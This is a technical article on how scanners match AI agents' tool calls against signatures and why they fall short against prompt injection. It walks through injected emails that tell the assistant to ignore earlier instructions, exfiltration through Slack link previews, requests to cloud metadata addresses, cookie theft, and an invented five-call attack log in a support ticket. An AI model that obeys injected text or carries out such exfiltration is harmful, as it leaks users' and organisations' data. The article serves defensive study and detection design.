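# Pattern-based detection of malicious tool calls by AI agents, and its limits against prompt injection

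## Tool calls, prompt injection and the log a scanner reads

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools, which are functions that read email, fetch web pages, run commands or change files. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, the software carries it out. Pattern-based detection compares tool calls with descriptions of known dangerous ones, such as a request to an internal network address, a read of a browser's cookies or a fetch from an unfamiliar outside host. Dangerous calls can result from prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. How much a scanner can do about prompt injection depends on what the call and the log contain.

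### From a request to a logged call

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps, two of them optional. The model first receives the developer's system prompt and the user's request. Some agents then retrieve documents from a database, and some have the model reason in writing about what to do next. The model then generates a tool call, and the software passes it to the tool's environment, such as a mailbox or a shell. The result goes into the model's context, the single body of text from which it generates its next output, and the loop repeats. A model that has just read an inbox therefore has every message in its context when it writes its next call.

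Suppose a user asks an email assistant to answer a message from Peter. The assistant calls one tool to read the inbox and another to send the reply. The second call could leave a record like this invented one:

```
{
  "session":   "conv_81",
  "time":      "2026-03-04T10:15:22Z",
  "call_id":   "2",
  "tool":      "send_email",
  "arguments": {"to": "peter@example.com",
                "subject": "Re: Are you free tomorrow?",
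                "body": "Yes, any time after three."},
  "result":    "sent"
}
```

A tool-call log is a series of records, one for each call. The model supplies the tool name and the arguments, and the software adds the session identifier, the time and the result the tool returned. The session identifier links the call to others in the same conversation, and the time puts them in order. The result field is still empty when the model proposes a call.

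Real logs vary in how much of this they hold. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a specification from an open-source project for monitoring software, gives standard names to the tool, the call's identifier, its arguments, its result and the conversation. It provides for a result only if the call succeeded, and it warns that arguments and results may contain sensitive information. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, makes the chat history, including tool calls and their responses, an opt-in field. If an operator leaves that field off for privacy and also drops the arguments, a scanner can tell from the log that the agent sent an email but not to whom.

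### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Here the attacker plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve, without ever touching the victim's system. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications of their own. When a user opened Bing's sidebar on a web page, text on that page could reach the model even if the user could not see it. They also described attacks through emails and code repositories. The planted text could also control whether and how the application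 called other programs through their APIs, which in an agent are its tools.

The weakness resembles SQL injection, in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which ensure the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from everything that came before, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. Developers do put markers between the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes everything as one sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can SQL injection, and advises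 developers to plan for limiting the damage.

An agent also cannot ignore everything it reads, because users ask agents to follow a configuration file, or to take one action if a page contains a certain item and another if it does not. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and criticise existing defences and benchmarks for largely overlooking them. A defence that blocks retrieved content will appear effective on any test that never requires the agent to act on that content.

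Invariant Labs, a Swiss company that makes security tools for agents, gives an example of an injected call in its scanner's documentation. A user asks an assistant to reply to Peter. The inbox contains Peter's question and a message from an attacker, who has used the subject line to order the assistant to ignore all earlier instructions. The assistant then calls the ordinary email tool with a recipient, subject and body in the correct fields, but the recipient is the attacker and the subject is "User Inbox".

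This call is well formed because the model wrote it in its usual format. The attacker did not have to know that format. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker might only need to define a goal and could leave the model to work out the steps. The call also runs with the permissions that the user gave the assistant, so the mail server's permission checks would not block it. Security specialists call an assistant used in this way a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that an outsider has tricked into making a privileged request. David C estimates that the worst case is the same as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. The call would also have been identical if the user had wanted to send a copy of the inbox to that address.

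### Where a scanner can sit

A defender can look for the attack at several points in the loop, starting with the incoming content before the model reads it. Wang and colleagues count 11 such detection filters among 41 papers on defences. Fixed patterns are unreliable at this stage. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Of the 37 attack papers in the survey, 27 focus on payloads that escape notice, for instance by being hidden in an image or an unusual encoding.

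An attacker can also plant instructions in a tool's description, the short text a model reads when choosing among its tools. Whoever supplies the tool also supplies this text. Snyk, the security company that bought Invariant Labs in 2025, credits Invariant with naming this attack "tool poisoning". A scanner for it inspects a tool when somebody installs or updates it, and doesn't need to examine tool calls.

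Pattern-based detection of tool calls works later in the loop, on the proposed call or on the finished log. A pre-execution gate holds the proposed call, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. A post-hoc scan checks the log after the calls have run. David C gives some support to both methods, advising developers to focus more on deterministic safeguards (ones without a language model) that constrain what the system does, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. David C also recommends logging tool use and API calls, including failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right and the failures may show up first.

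The same rules can work at both points. With Invariant Labs' scanner, a developer can load a recorded trace, which is an ordered list of messages, calls and results, and get back a list of violations. The developer can also put a monitor inside the agent's loop, which checks the trace so far before each tool runs and can check it again once the result arrives. A violation raises an error that stops the agent from continuing.

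A gate has less information than a post-hoc scan, which also covers the result of every call and everything the agent did afterwards. The gate has only the proposed call and the history up to that point. It also has less time, because the agent waits for the answer, and it must run in software that can hold the call back. OpenTelemetry distinguishes functions, for which the model generates the arguments and the client's own software runs the code, from extensions, which run on the agent's side. A company that rents its agent from a supplier may be able to gate only the functions, and may learn about extension calls from the log, if the supplier provides one.

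A post-hoc scan cannot undo a tool call. If it finds an email that sent the inbox to an attacker, the messages have already leaked, and the alert is useful for cleaning up, changing passwords and writing the next rule.

### Signatures, from network packets to agent traces

Both kinds of check depend on signatures, an idea from network security. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2007, defines a signature as "a pattern that corresponds to a known threat". Signature-based detection compares these patterns with observed events. One of the guide's examples is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe, which are characteristics of a known piece of malware. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, a signature for the old name no longer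 matches. NIST rated the method very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against new threats, disguised threats and many variants of known threats. For a tool call, the signature is usually a regular expression (a formula for matching text) or a typed rule about the tool and its arguments.

The guide also distinguishes detection systems, which record and report incidents, from prevention systems, which can also try to stop them. Administrators can usually turn off the prevention features and use the same product only for detection. A pre-execution gate differs from a post-hoc scan in much the same way, because it can try to stop a tool call before it runs.

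Any such system makes mistakes in both directions. It flags harmless activity, a false positive, and it overlooks malicious activity, a false negative. Two rates express this for tool calls:

- False positive rate = harmless calls that the scanner flags ÷ all harmless calls.
- Miss rate, or false negative rate = calls that the scanner should block but lets through ÷ all calls that it should block.

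The false positive rate is a share of harmless calls and the miss rate is a share of malicious ones, so when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alerts false. If an agent service makes 10,000 calls in a day and 10 come from injections, a scanner with a 1% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate catches 8 of the 10 bad calls. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 100 of its 108 alerts are false.

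NIST holds that nobody can eliminate both missed attacks and false alarms, and that reducing one usually increases the other. According to the guide, many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and accept more false alarms, which analysts then have to sort. That trade-off suits a post-hoc scan better than a gate, where every false alarm interrupts a user's work. The error rates of a rule set also vary with the environment it runs in. NIST (2003), a bulletin on testing intrusion detection, defines the false-alarm measurement for a given environment and time frame. The same signatures could produce quite different rates for an agent that books meetings and an agent that administers servers, because much of the second agent's routine work looks like an attack.

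Invariant Labs brought this kind of scanning to agents in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reports that the company was then a new spin-off from the university ETH Zurich. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the scanner's code repository to 8 May 2024. The purpose was debugging as well as security. In July 2024 the company published lessons from hundreds of traces of web agents, aiming to find and fix the agents' failures. Invariant Labs' later *Invariant Agent Stack* describes a scanner pattern that detects when an agent scrolls down a file three times in a row, a sign that it is stuck. The company later added a gateway. According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Security*, the gateway sits between the agent, the model and the tool providers and intercepts every call, so an operator can apply rules without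 major changes to the agent's code.

NIST described signature-based detection as comparing signatures with the current unit of activity, such as a single packet. Invariant Labs' rule language can also link one call to a later one, which makes session rules possible. In the inbox example, the rule fires when the agent has read the inbox and then sends an email to anyone except Peter. A signature that checked only the email call would have missed an email to the attacker, unless somebody had already listed the attacker's address. But the session rule works only because its author knew in advance that Peter was the only proper recipient. If the user had asked the assistant to copy in a colleague, the rule would have flagged that email too.

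## How a pattern scanner turns a logged call into a verdict

Two papers on open-source designs describe, step by step, how a pattern scanner turns a tool call into a verdict such as "allow" or "block". *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that checks every call before the agent's software runs it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a gate with extra components for handling disguised shell commands and sequences of calls. The same steps also work on a stored log.

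### Extracting and normalising the text

The arguments of a tool call can contain lists and objects inside one another, as in this invented call:

```
{
  "tool": "run_batch",
  "arguments": {
    "label": "nightly check",
    "jobs": [
      {"kind": "fetch",
       "options": {"host": "10.0.4.7", "path": "/health"}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The scanner first collects every string, here "nightly check", "fetch", "10.0.4.7" and "/health". If it read only the top level, it would find the label but miss the address. AEGIS reads at most 32 levels and 10,000 strings, so a very large call cannot stall it. If it reaches either limit before the end of the arguments, it flags the call as suspicious. Yuan and colleagues tested this with harmful text at several depths. The extractor found the text at levels 9 and 20. When the text was at level 50, the extractor reached the depth limit first and flagged the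 call for that reason.

AEGIS classifies a call first by the content of its arguments and then by the tool's name, so a database command sent through a tool with a harmless-sounding name still counts as a database command.

The next step is normalisation. A shell accepts the same command in many forms, because the writer can keep part of it in a variable, encode its letters as numbers or split a word between quotation marks. AgentTrust has nine rewriting steps that undo such disguises. The steps only edit text and never run any part of the command, because running an untrusted command could cause the harm that the scanner is meant to prevent. As a result, some disguises survive. Yang lists nested encodings among the known failures, where the normaliser removes only the outer layer.

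AgentTrust checks the original text along with every rewritten version, so a bad rewrite can cause a false alarm but can't hide anything that was visible in the original.

The AEGIS paper includes encoded forms in its patterns and describes no separate normaliser, a step that rewrites input into a standard form before matching. For path traversal, in which a file path climbs out of the folder it should stay in, four patterns cover the plain form, two levels of encoding and a trick with an invisible character. This works for a small rule set, but each new encoding requires another version of every pattern it could disguise, while a normaliser would need only one new step.

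### Matching, combining and deciding

AEGIS compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories: seven for SQL injection, four for path traversal, four for shell injection, three for prompt injection, two for sensitive files, one for data leaving the organisation and one for personal data. The number of patterns is a poor measure of coverage, because a single pattern can hold many alternatives. The three for prompt injection contain 17 sub-patterns, and the one for personal data covers 11 types.

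AEGIS then applies the operator's own policies. Yuan and colleagues give an example that keeps a database read-only by refusing any query containing a word such as DELETE, DROP or UPDATE. The policy would also refuse a harmless query on a column named UPDATED_AT, because the pattern matches those letters anywhere in the query.

AgentTrust matches in two layers. A set of 42 patterns first records features of the call, in the groups file system, shell, network and credentials, and gives each feature a severity. A set of 170 rules then assigns risk levels and verdicts. Each rule has a regular expression and a list of the call types it applies to. Opening a file of secrets, for example, gets a medium risk and a warning, while a forced deletion of a whole folder gets a critical risk and a block. A rule for the nightly check above might look like this, in roughly AgentTrust's format:

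```
id:          EX-01
name:        Request to a private address
applies to:  network requests
pattern:     ^10\.\d+\.\d+\.\d+$
risk:        medium
verdict:     review
```

Several rules often match the same call, and the scanner has to combine them. AgentTrust takes the highest severity:

- Risk of the call = max(risk₁, risk₂, …, riskₙ), where none < low < medium < high < critical.

It treats verdicts in the same way, so the strictest one applies. If the nightly check also matched a low-risk rule about unencrypted connections, its risk would stay at medium. Ten weak signals therefore count for no more than one. Nor can one rule cancel another, so an operator who knows that the nightly check is harmless can't write a rule to clear it and has to make an exception elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues suggest making such exceptions in AEGIS through server settings for individual tools.

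AgentTrust has four verdicts. ALLOW and WARN let the call run, BLOCK stops it, and REVIEW sends it to a person or a second policy. AEGIS has three: allow, block and pending. Its published decision code blocks a call that violates a policy, and marks a call as pending if it violates no policy but its risk is high or critical. While a call is pending, the agent waits and the software checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has answered. In the paper's sample responses, AEGIS blocks an attempt to read a private SSH key and waits for a person's decision on a command that would delete a running server process.

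AgentTrust allows any call that matches no pattern or rule, which makes its rule set a denylist. Yang describes this default as deliberate. An operator can change it to REVIEW, but would then need explicit rules for routine calls, or a reviewer would have to look at most of the agent's work. If the scanner itself crashes, the verdict is always REVIEW.

AgentTrust attaches a confidence score to each verdict. The score is 0.60 when nothing matched and 0.95 when both a pattern and a rule matched. Yang chose these constants so that more evidence gives a higher score. A score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of such calls are harmless.

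### Internal addresses

An agent often runs inside an organisation's network, where it can reach machines that an outsider cannot. If an attacker gets it to send a request to one of them, security specialists call the attack server-side request forgery (SSRF). Certain address ranges never belong to public websites, so a signature can list them. Zeph's *MCP Security*, the documentation of an open-source agent, gives these ranges for connections that the agent refuses:

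| Range | Type | What usually answers there |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 and ::1 | Loopback | Programs on the agent's own machine |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16 | Private | Other machines on the internal network |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local | Machines and services on the same network link |
| 0.0.0.0 | Unspecified | Often the agent's own machine |

The number after the slash gives the count of leading bits that stay fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that begins with 10.

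The most important link-local address is 169.254.169.254, where cloud providers run a metadata service that gives a rented machine information about itself and can also supply credentials. *Cloud Instance Metadata Credential Path HTTP Request*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, looks for requests to this address for credentials or access tokens on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An attacker with those credentials may be able to use whatever cloud services the machine can use.

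The simplest signature searches the call for the text "169.254.169.254". But an address is a number, and software accepts the same number in several notations. Elastic's *Web Server Cloud Metadata SSRF Request*, a rule that matches text in logged web addresses, therefore lists eight spellings of this address, in different number bases and encodings, plus the addresses and hostnames that other services use. Elastic's *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* checks the destination of the network connection instead. By then the operating system has converted every spelling to the same number, so one comparison is enough. However, the rule needs network connection data, which a tool-call log doesn't contain.

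A scanner that has only the call can parse the address, convert it to a number and check whether the number falls in a listed range. Parsing handles alternative spellings of an address but not hostnames, because a harmless-looking name can point to an internal machine. The scanner therefore also has to look up the name's address, as Zeph does before it connects. In *MCP Security Considerations*, an individual submission to the Internet's main standards body, Syed (2026) warns that even this can fail if the attacker changes the name's address between the check and the connection. The gap is much longer for a post-hoc scan. If it looks up the name a day later, it may get a different address from the one the agent's request went to.

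Syed's draft concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents connect to tools provided by programs called MCP servers. Any tool that accepts a web address can send a request, whatever its stated purpose. The security firm Bishop Fox says that in January 2026 researchers found that an MCP server from Microsoft for converting documents would open any address, including that of the metadata service. A signature that covered only tools with "http" or "fetch" in their names would have missed it. The vulnerability database GCVE lists a similar fault from October 2026, in which a web-scraping tool for agents never applied its package's check for private addresses. AEGIS's published categories don't include internal addresses, so an operator would have to add a policy for them.

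Even a correct match may not show whether the call is harmful. In Yang's example, a monitoring agent may request an internal service's health page all day, and an agent under an attacker's control might send the same request to find out which services exist. AgentTrust can pass ambiguous calls to an optional LLM judge. A call to the metadata address is less ambiguous, because there is seldom a good reason for a model to propose one. Cloud software contacts that address routinely, but through its own libraries, so those requests appear in a network log and not among the agent's tool calls.

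### Cookies and stored sessions

When somebody logs in to a website, the site usually stores a session cookie in the browser, a string that identifies the user on every later request. Anyone who copies it can often act as that user without a password until the session ends. Many browser tools let an agent run JavaScript in the page open in its user's browser, where the property `document.cookie` returns the cookies that scripts may read. Sites can hide a cookie from page scripts by marking it HttpOnly, but the browser's debugging interface, which automation software uses, can still return it. A signature for scripts therefore has to cover both the property name and the debugging commands that list cookies.

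An agent with access to files can also get a logged-in session from them. Browsers keep their cookies in a database in the user's profile folder, and automation software can save a session to an ordinary file for later use. The signature for detecting access to these files is a list of file and folder names. AEGIS checks for 14 sensitive paths, but no browser cookie store is among the ones that Yuan and colleagues name, which are password files, SSH keys, and settings files for cloud services and other software.

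Both signatures will also match ordinary work. A developer who asks an agent to repair a login page may want it to read the cookies, and automated tests often load a saved session. Scripts are also hard to match reliably, because JavaScript can assemble a property name from parts. Parsing the code is better than searching its text. *Advanced Guardrails*, the manual for Invariant Labs' rule language, describes a detector that parses Python code and lists the functions the code calls. A rule based on that list ignores comments that merely mention a function, but it can still miss a name that the program computes at runtime.

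In a finished log, the scanner can also look for the cookie in the call's result, however the script obtained it. But session cookies are hard to recognise because each site makes up its own format. They are not among the four types of secret that the manual says Invariant Labs' detector returns: GitHub tokens, Amazon access keys, Azure storage keys and Slack tokens.

### Requests to outside hosts

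An agent compromised by prompt injection still has to send out any valuable data it finds. A scanner can check four properties of an outgoing request, and the first is its destination. For email, Invariant Labs shows an allowlist rule that raises an error unless the recipient's address is at the company's own domain, and a denylist rule that raises one only for a named bad domain. Such patterns must specify where the domain ends, because a regular expression without an end marker also matches any longer text that begins the same way.

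A denylist misses newly registered domains, and an attacker can register one for each attack. AgentTrust's production rules contain no list of made-up attacker domains, and Yang expects operators to supply feeds of known malicious domains. An allowlist suits an assistant that deals with a few partners, but it is of little use to an agent whose job is to browse the web. It also does not help if an attacker can collect data from a permitted host, such as a public file-sharing site.

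The request's method is weaker evidence. A scanner can reasonably raise the risk for a POST request to an unfamiliar host, because a POST carries a body and a GET normally does not. But it should not clear a request just because it is a GET, since a GET can carry data in the web address. Invariant Labs' *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes an attack in which one GET request can deliver arbitrary data to the attacker's server.

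AEGIS has one pattern for data leaving the organisation, which matches any call that contains more than 5 KB and an external address. In the paper's sample, it blocks a call that sends 12 KB of customer records. The rule is good at catching bulk theft, but it misses a 200-character session cookie, which is far below the threshold, and may flag a legitimate report to a client that exceeds it.

The last property is the content of the request. AEGIS's pattern for personal data recognises card numbers, social security numbers and API keys, among other things. In another sample, AEGIS holds an email containing a customer's social security number until a reviewer decides. Encoding the data defeats such patterns, and sometimes the data isn't in the call at all. Yang gives the example of an upload command that sends whatever another program passes to it. The command's text is the same whether the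 upload is harmless or catastrophic.

### Rules over several calls

Session rules use the order of calls as evidence. In Invariant Labs' rule language, such a rule sets conditions on two or more events in the trace. The operator "->" means that one event comes somewhere after another, and "~>" means that it comes immediately after. The analyser reports a violation if any combination of events meets all the conditions. The software can then return the error to the agent or ask a person to confirm the call.

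Invariant Labs developed one such rule from an attack that exploits link previews. A user asks an agent to read customer feedback in a spreadsheet and send the worst comments to the user in Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker has planted an instruction in the feedback that makes the agent add a link to its summary, with data from the spreadsheet in the link's address. The message goes only to the user, but Slack automatically opens the link to show a preview, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The company says it confirmed the weakness in two widely used agent systems and both providers fixed it.

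Neither of the agent's calls would match the signatures for internal addresses or outside hosts, because the first reads a document and the second sends a short message to the right person. Invariant Labs' rule fires if the agent reads a Google document or spreadsheet and later sends a Slack message with previews turned on. It does not check for an injection or even a link, so rewording the injection makes no difference. The rule also blocks legitimate summaries, but this does little harm because the agent can send them with previews off.

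The "->" operator checks only the order of events, although Invariant Labs describes it as a way to detect data flow. The rule does not establish that the message contains anything from the spreadsheet. It still fires if the agent reads a spreadsheet in the morning and sends an unrelated greeting that afternoon in the same session.

AgentTrust uses fixed chains of steps. Yang defines seven, and the one for data theft has three steps: read something sensitive, encode it, and send it to an outside host. The scanner goes through the session's history, finds the earliest call that fits the first step, and searches forward from there for the next, allowing other calls in between. Each chain requires a minimum number of matching steps. A lower minimum catches shorter versions of the attack but also flags harmless sessions that happen to include some of the steps.

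Yang's paper is unclear about what happens next. According to a caption, the third step triggers a block. In the published algorithm, however, the alert raises the call's risk level but doesn't change the verdict. Read literally, the algorithm would let a call with a WARN verdict run even though the report lists its risk as critical. An operator should test this before relying on the chains to stop anything. Yang also claims that earlier systems lacked this kind of session detection and marks Invariant Labs as having none, although the company had published its rule on link previews in July 2024.

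Some scanners also use simpler two-step rules. CloneGuard, a scanner for the coding agent Claude Code, has a rule that detects when the agent reads a credential file and then tries to send data over the network, according to its maker. All such rules depend on the session identifier. If the log lacks it, or the agent reads the secret in one session and sends it in another, the scanner can't connect the two steps.

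Session rules are also easy to get wrong. One of Invariant Labs' examples is meant to stop an agent from running a risky kind of code after it has visited an untrusted website, but the printed pattern matches addresses that begin with trusted.com, the opposite of what the caption describes. Later systems such as *Sapien* (2026), which enforces rules that depend on what has happened so far, allow more elaborate policies and so leave more room for mistakes. *Tether* (2026) offers a way to check the policy itself. The user describes a state that should never occur, such as a secret having left the network. A language model then tries to write a proof that no sequence of calls permitted by the policy leads to that state, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. If the state is reachable, a search may find a sequence of calls that leads to it. The proof covers only the policy as written,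 so it will not reveal a danger that the policy's author left out.

### Rules for stored logs

Many organisations already use security information and event management (SIEM) software to collect logs from all their systems in one place and run detection rules over them. Mooney's *MCP security risks* sets out such rules for customers of the monitoring company Datadog. The first step is to log every tool call with its parameters and errors, the status of each response, all login attempts, and any change to the tools. Operators can do this on their own MCP servers, but outside suppliers choose which fields to provide, and the rules can only use those fields.

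One of Mooney's rules is close to an ordinary signature. It flags characters that separate shell commands, such as semicolons, in places where they do not belong. In the example, somebody has taken a search for open tickets and added a command that downloads and runs a script. The rule works well there because semicolons are rare in ticket searches, but it would be useless for an agent that writes shell commands all day.

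Other rules compare current calls with past ones. One raises an alert when the number of calls to a server departs from its usual level. Another does the same for failed or unauthorised calls, since a hidden instruction may make an agent try a forbidden resource repeatedly. A third flags queries that differ from a tool's usual ones, which can catch attacks that nobody has described in advance. These rules need a history of normal use, so they are of little help with a new agent or one whose work changes from day to day. An attack that needs only one call won't show up in the counts.

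Mooney recommends combining signals. A burst of calls followed immediately by strange queries is stronger evidence than either alone, and so is a burst from an account with recent failed logins. To reduce noise, a rule can include a suppression list of sources to ignore, such as servers in a test environment.

### An example with five calls

Suppose a user asks a support assistant to answer ticket 4127. The person who opened the ticket is an attacker and has put instructions in it. The tool that reads tickets also returns the staff's private notes on the customer's account, and whoever opened a ticket can read the comments on it. The scanner has these invented rules:

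- A request to an internal address is critical, and the scanner blocks it.
- A read of browser cookies is high-risk and goes to review.
- A request to an outside host that is not on the allowlist is medium-risk and gets a warning.
- More than 5 KB of data, or a secret in a recognised format, in a request to an outside host is critical, and the scanner blocks it.
- A read of cookies or credentials followed by a request to an outside host is critical, and the scanner blocks the request.

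The log is also invented. It comes from a post-hoc scan, so all five calls have already run. The last column gives the verdict the same rules would have returned at a gate.

| Call | Tool and arguments | Result | Rules that fire | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_ticket`, ticket 4127 | The attacker's message and the staff notes | None | Allow |
| 2 | `run_script`, a script that reads `document.cookie` | A session cookie of 180 characters | Cookie read | Review |
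| 3 | `http_get`, host 169.254.169.254 | Error 401, unauthorised | Internal address | Block |
| 4 | `http_post`, host collector.example.net, with the cookie in the body | Accepted | Host not on the allowlist; cookie read followed by outside request | Block |
| 5 | `add_comment`, ticket 4127, "Renews 1 June, 30% discount approved" | Posted | None | Allow |

The first call brings in the injection, but the attacker's text is in the result. The arguments contain only a ticket number, so a scanner that reads arguments has nothing to match. Calls 2 and 3 each match a single signature. Only the session rule catches call 4. The cookie is too short to trigger the size limit and has no recognised format, so on its own the request would get only a warning and would run.

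Call 5 gives away a private record but matches no pattern. The user gave the assistant the comment tool to comment on tickets, and this comment goes to the ticket the user named. The call involves no outside host, and the comment is short and contains no password, card number or other data that a pattern could recognise. The operator could add a session rule against commenting on a ticket after reading one, but that would flag every answer the assistant writes.

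An example rule from Invariant Labs comes close. It fires if a recognised secret appears anywhere in the session and the agent later posts a comment. It does not fire here, because the metadata service refused call 3 and the cookie's format is unknown. If the service had returned Amazon access keys, the rule would probably have flagged call 5, even though the comment contains no key.

A gate could also stop call 5 indirectly. Operators can set AEGIS, built by Yuan and colleagues, to withdraw an agent's access after repeated violations, and calls 2 to 4 could trigger that. But an attacker who wanted only the staff notes would not have needed those three calls, and the log would then show only an assistant reading a ticket and answering it. The arguments of call 5 don't indicate that the comment's text came from the staff notes or that the attacker can read the comment, and a scanner would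 need both facts to catch the leak.

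## What can be decided from a call's text, in theory

In the support-ticket example, the fifth call posted the staff's private notes as an ordinary comment, and no rule fired. An operator can add rules, but for some attacks no rule that reads only the calls would work. Long before there were AI agents, computer scientists studied which rules a monitor can enforce, and much of their theory applies to tool calls.

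### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that follow a single run of a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. For an agent, a run is one session's sequence of tool calls, and a pre-execution gate is a monitor of this kind. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

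- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. In symbols, if R is the set of runs that obey the rule and σ is any run:

- If σ is not in R, there is a step i such that no run beginning with the first i steps of σ is in R.

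The violation therefore shows at a definite point, and the monitor can stop the run just before it.

"Never contact an address in 10.0.0.0/8" is a safety property, because one call breaks it and no later call can undo that. Session rules also qualify, such as Schneider's example, which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops the run if the program tries to send a message in the second state. Invariant Labs has a rule of the same form, which forbids an agent from executing code after reading an email. Rules that require counting can also qualify. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, for which the gate keeps a running total.

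Ray's example of a rule that does not qualify is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. No finite log can show a violation, because the confirmation might still come. Adding a deadline would turn the rule into a safety property, but a gate still couldn't guarantee compliance, because it can't stop the deadline from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory to account for this by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

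Even when a rule is a safety property, a gate also needs the facts that the rule refers to. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a safety property without blocking any compliant call if it can keep track of the relevant history and gets correct answers to every question the rule depends on. "Never email personal data to anyone off the approved list" is a safety property, but whether a text contains personal data is partly a matter of judgement, and a pattern will sometimes get it wrong.

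A single call can also break the rule "never make a call that the user did not authorise" at a definite point, so Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out enforcing it. The obstacle is that the text of a call doesn't include what the user authorised.

### Rules about the flow of information

Some rules fail Schneider's first condition. For example, whether information flows from a secret to an output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run can't show that.

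*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with the example of a scheduling assistant. The assistant may tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the only difference is that the busy slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free and both offers are allowed, but the choice between them depends on the interview, so someone who knows how the assistant behaves could learn about the interview from the offer.

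The rule here requires two runs with the same request and the same free and busy times to disclose the same thing. A single run can't break this rule, because a violation takes two runs that disclose different things. So if a monitor reads one run at a time, every run it flags is compliant when taken alone. Pandey and colleagues conclude that such a monitor detects none of these violations if it never raises a false alarm. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so it also applies to a monitor that uses a language model instead of patterns.

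This was also tried with nine language models as judges. When the judges checked the steps of one run at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials. The ninth blocked it in three, which was close to its rate on a harmless control. All nine always blocked an obvious attack, in which an email was forwarded to an outsider. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and the other in 17.

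How often agents leak in this way is a separate question. In a small test of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 scheduling episodes, which puts the rate for that task below about 4%.

Monitors can still restrict information flow by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. For agents, the usual method is to track provenance. The software labels private or untrusted data, keeps the label on it as it moves, and blocks any call that would send it to the wrong place. The rule "no labelled value reaches an outside recipient" is a safety property because it can be checked on a single run and any violation happens at a specific call. However, it also blocks some harmless calls, and it misses the scheduling leak because no labelled value appears in the offer of a slot.

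In the support-ticket example, a label on the staff notes could have stopped the fifth call. But a language model mixes everything in its context, so a cautious tracker has to put the same label on whatever the model writes after reading the notes. The ticket tool returns the notes with every ticket, so the tracker would block every reply to a customer. It would be better to change the tool so that it returns tickets to the assistant without the notes. Pandey and colleagues make the same suggestion in general terms, saying that a monitor has nothing to detect if the agent generates each disclosure only from data it may disclose.

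### When the same call can be right or wrong

Most injected calls are a simpler problem than the scheduling leak, since one call does the damage. A scanner that reads only that call can still be unable to recognise it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a theorem about agents that applies equally to gates. With one of their examples, the argument goes as follows:

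1. A user asks an assistant to go through some legal emails and confirm receipt of finished contracts. The assistant sends a confirmation, as it should.
2. Another user asks only for a summary of the same emails. One of them claims that the assistant already has permission to send confirmations, and the assistant sends one, which it should not.
3. The two calls have the same tool, recipient, subject and body.
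4. A rule that reads only the call has the same input both times. It therefore lets the call through with the same probability, p, both times.
5. The chance of letting the bad call through is p and the chance of blocking the good one is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

A deterministic rule, such as a regular expression, is always wrong in one of the two cases. Combining many rules does not help. Ray shows that for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no rule or group of rules using the same information can go below it.

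How much this matters depends on how often harmless and injected calls match. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their theorem does not prove that such pairs exist in every deployment. An injected request for credentials from the cloud metadata address almost never matches a harmless call. Injected emails, comments and file edits very often do, because they are the agent's normal work.

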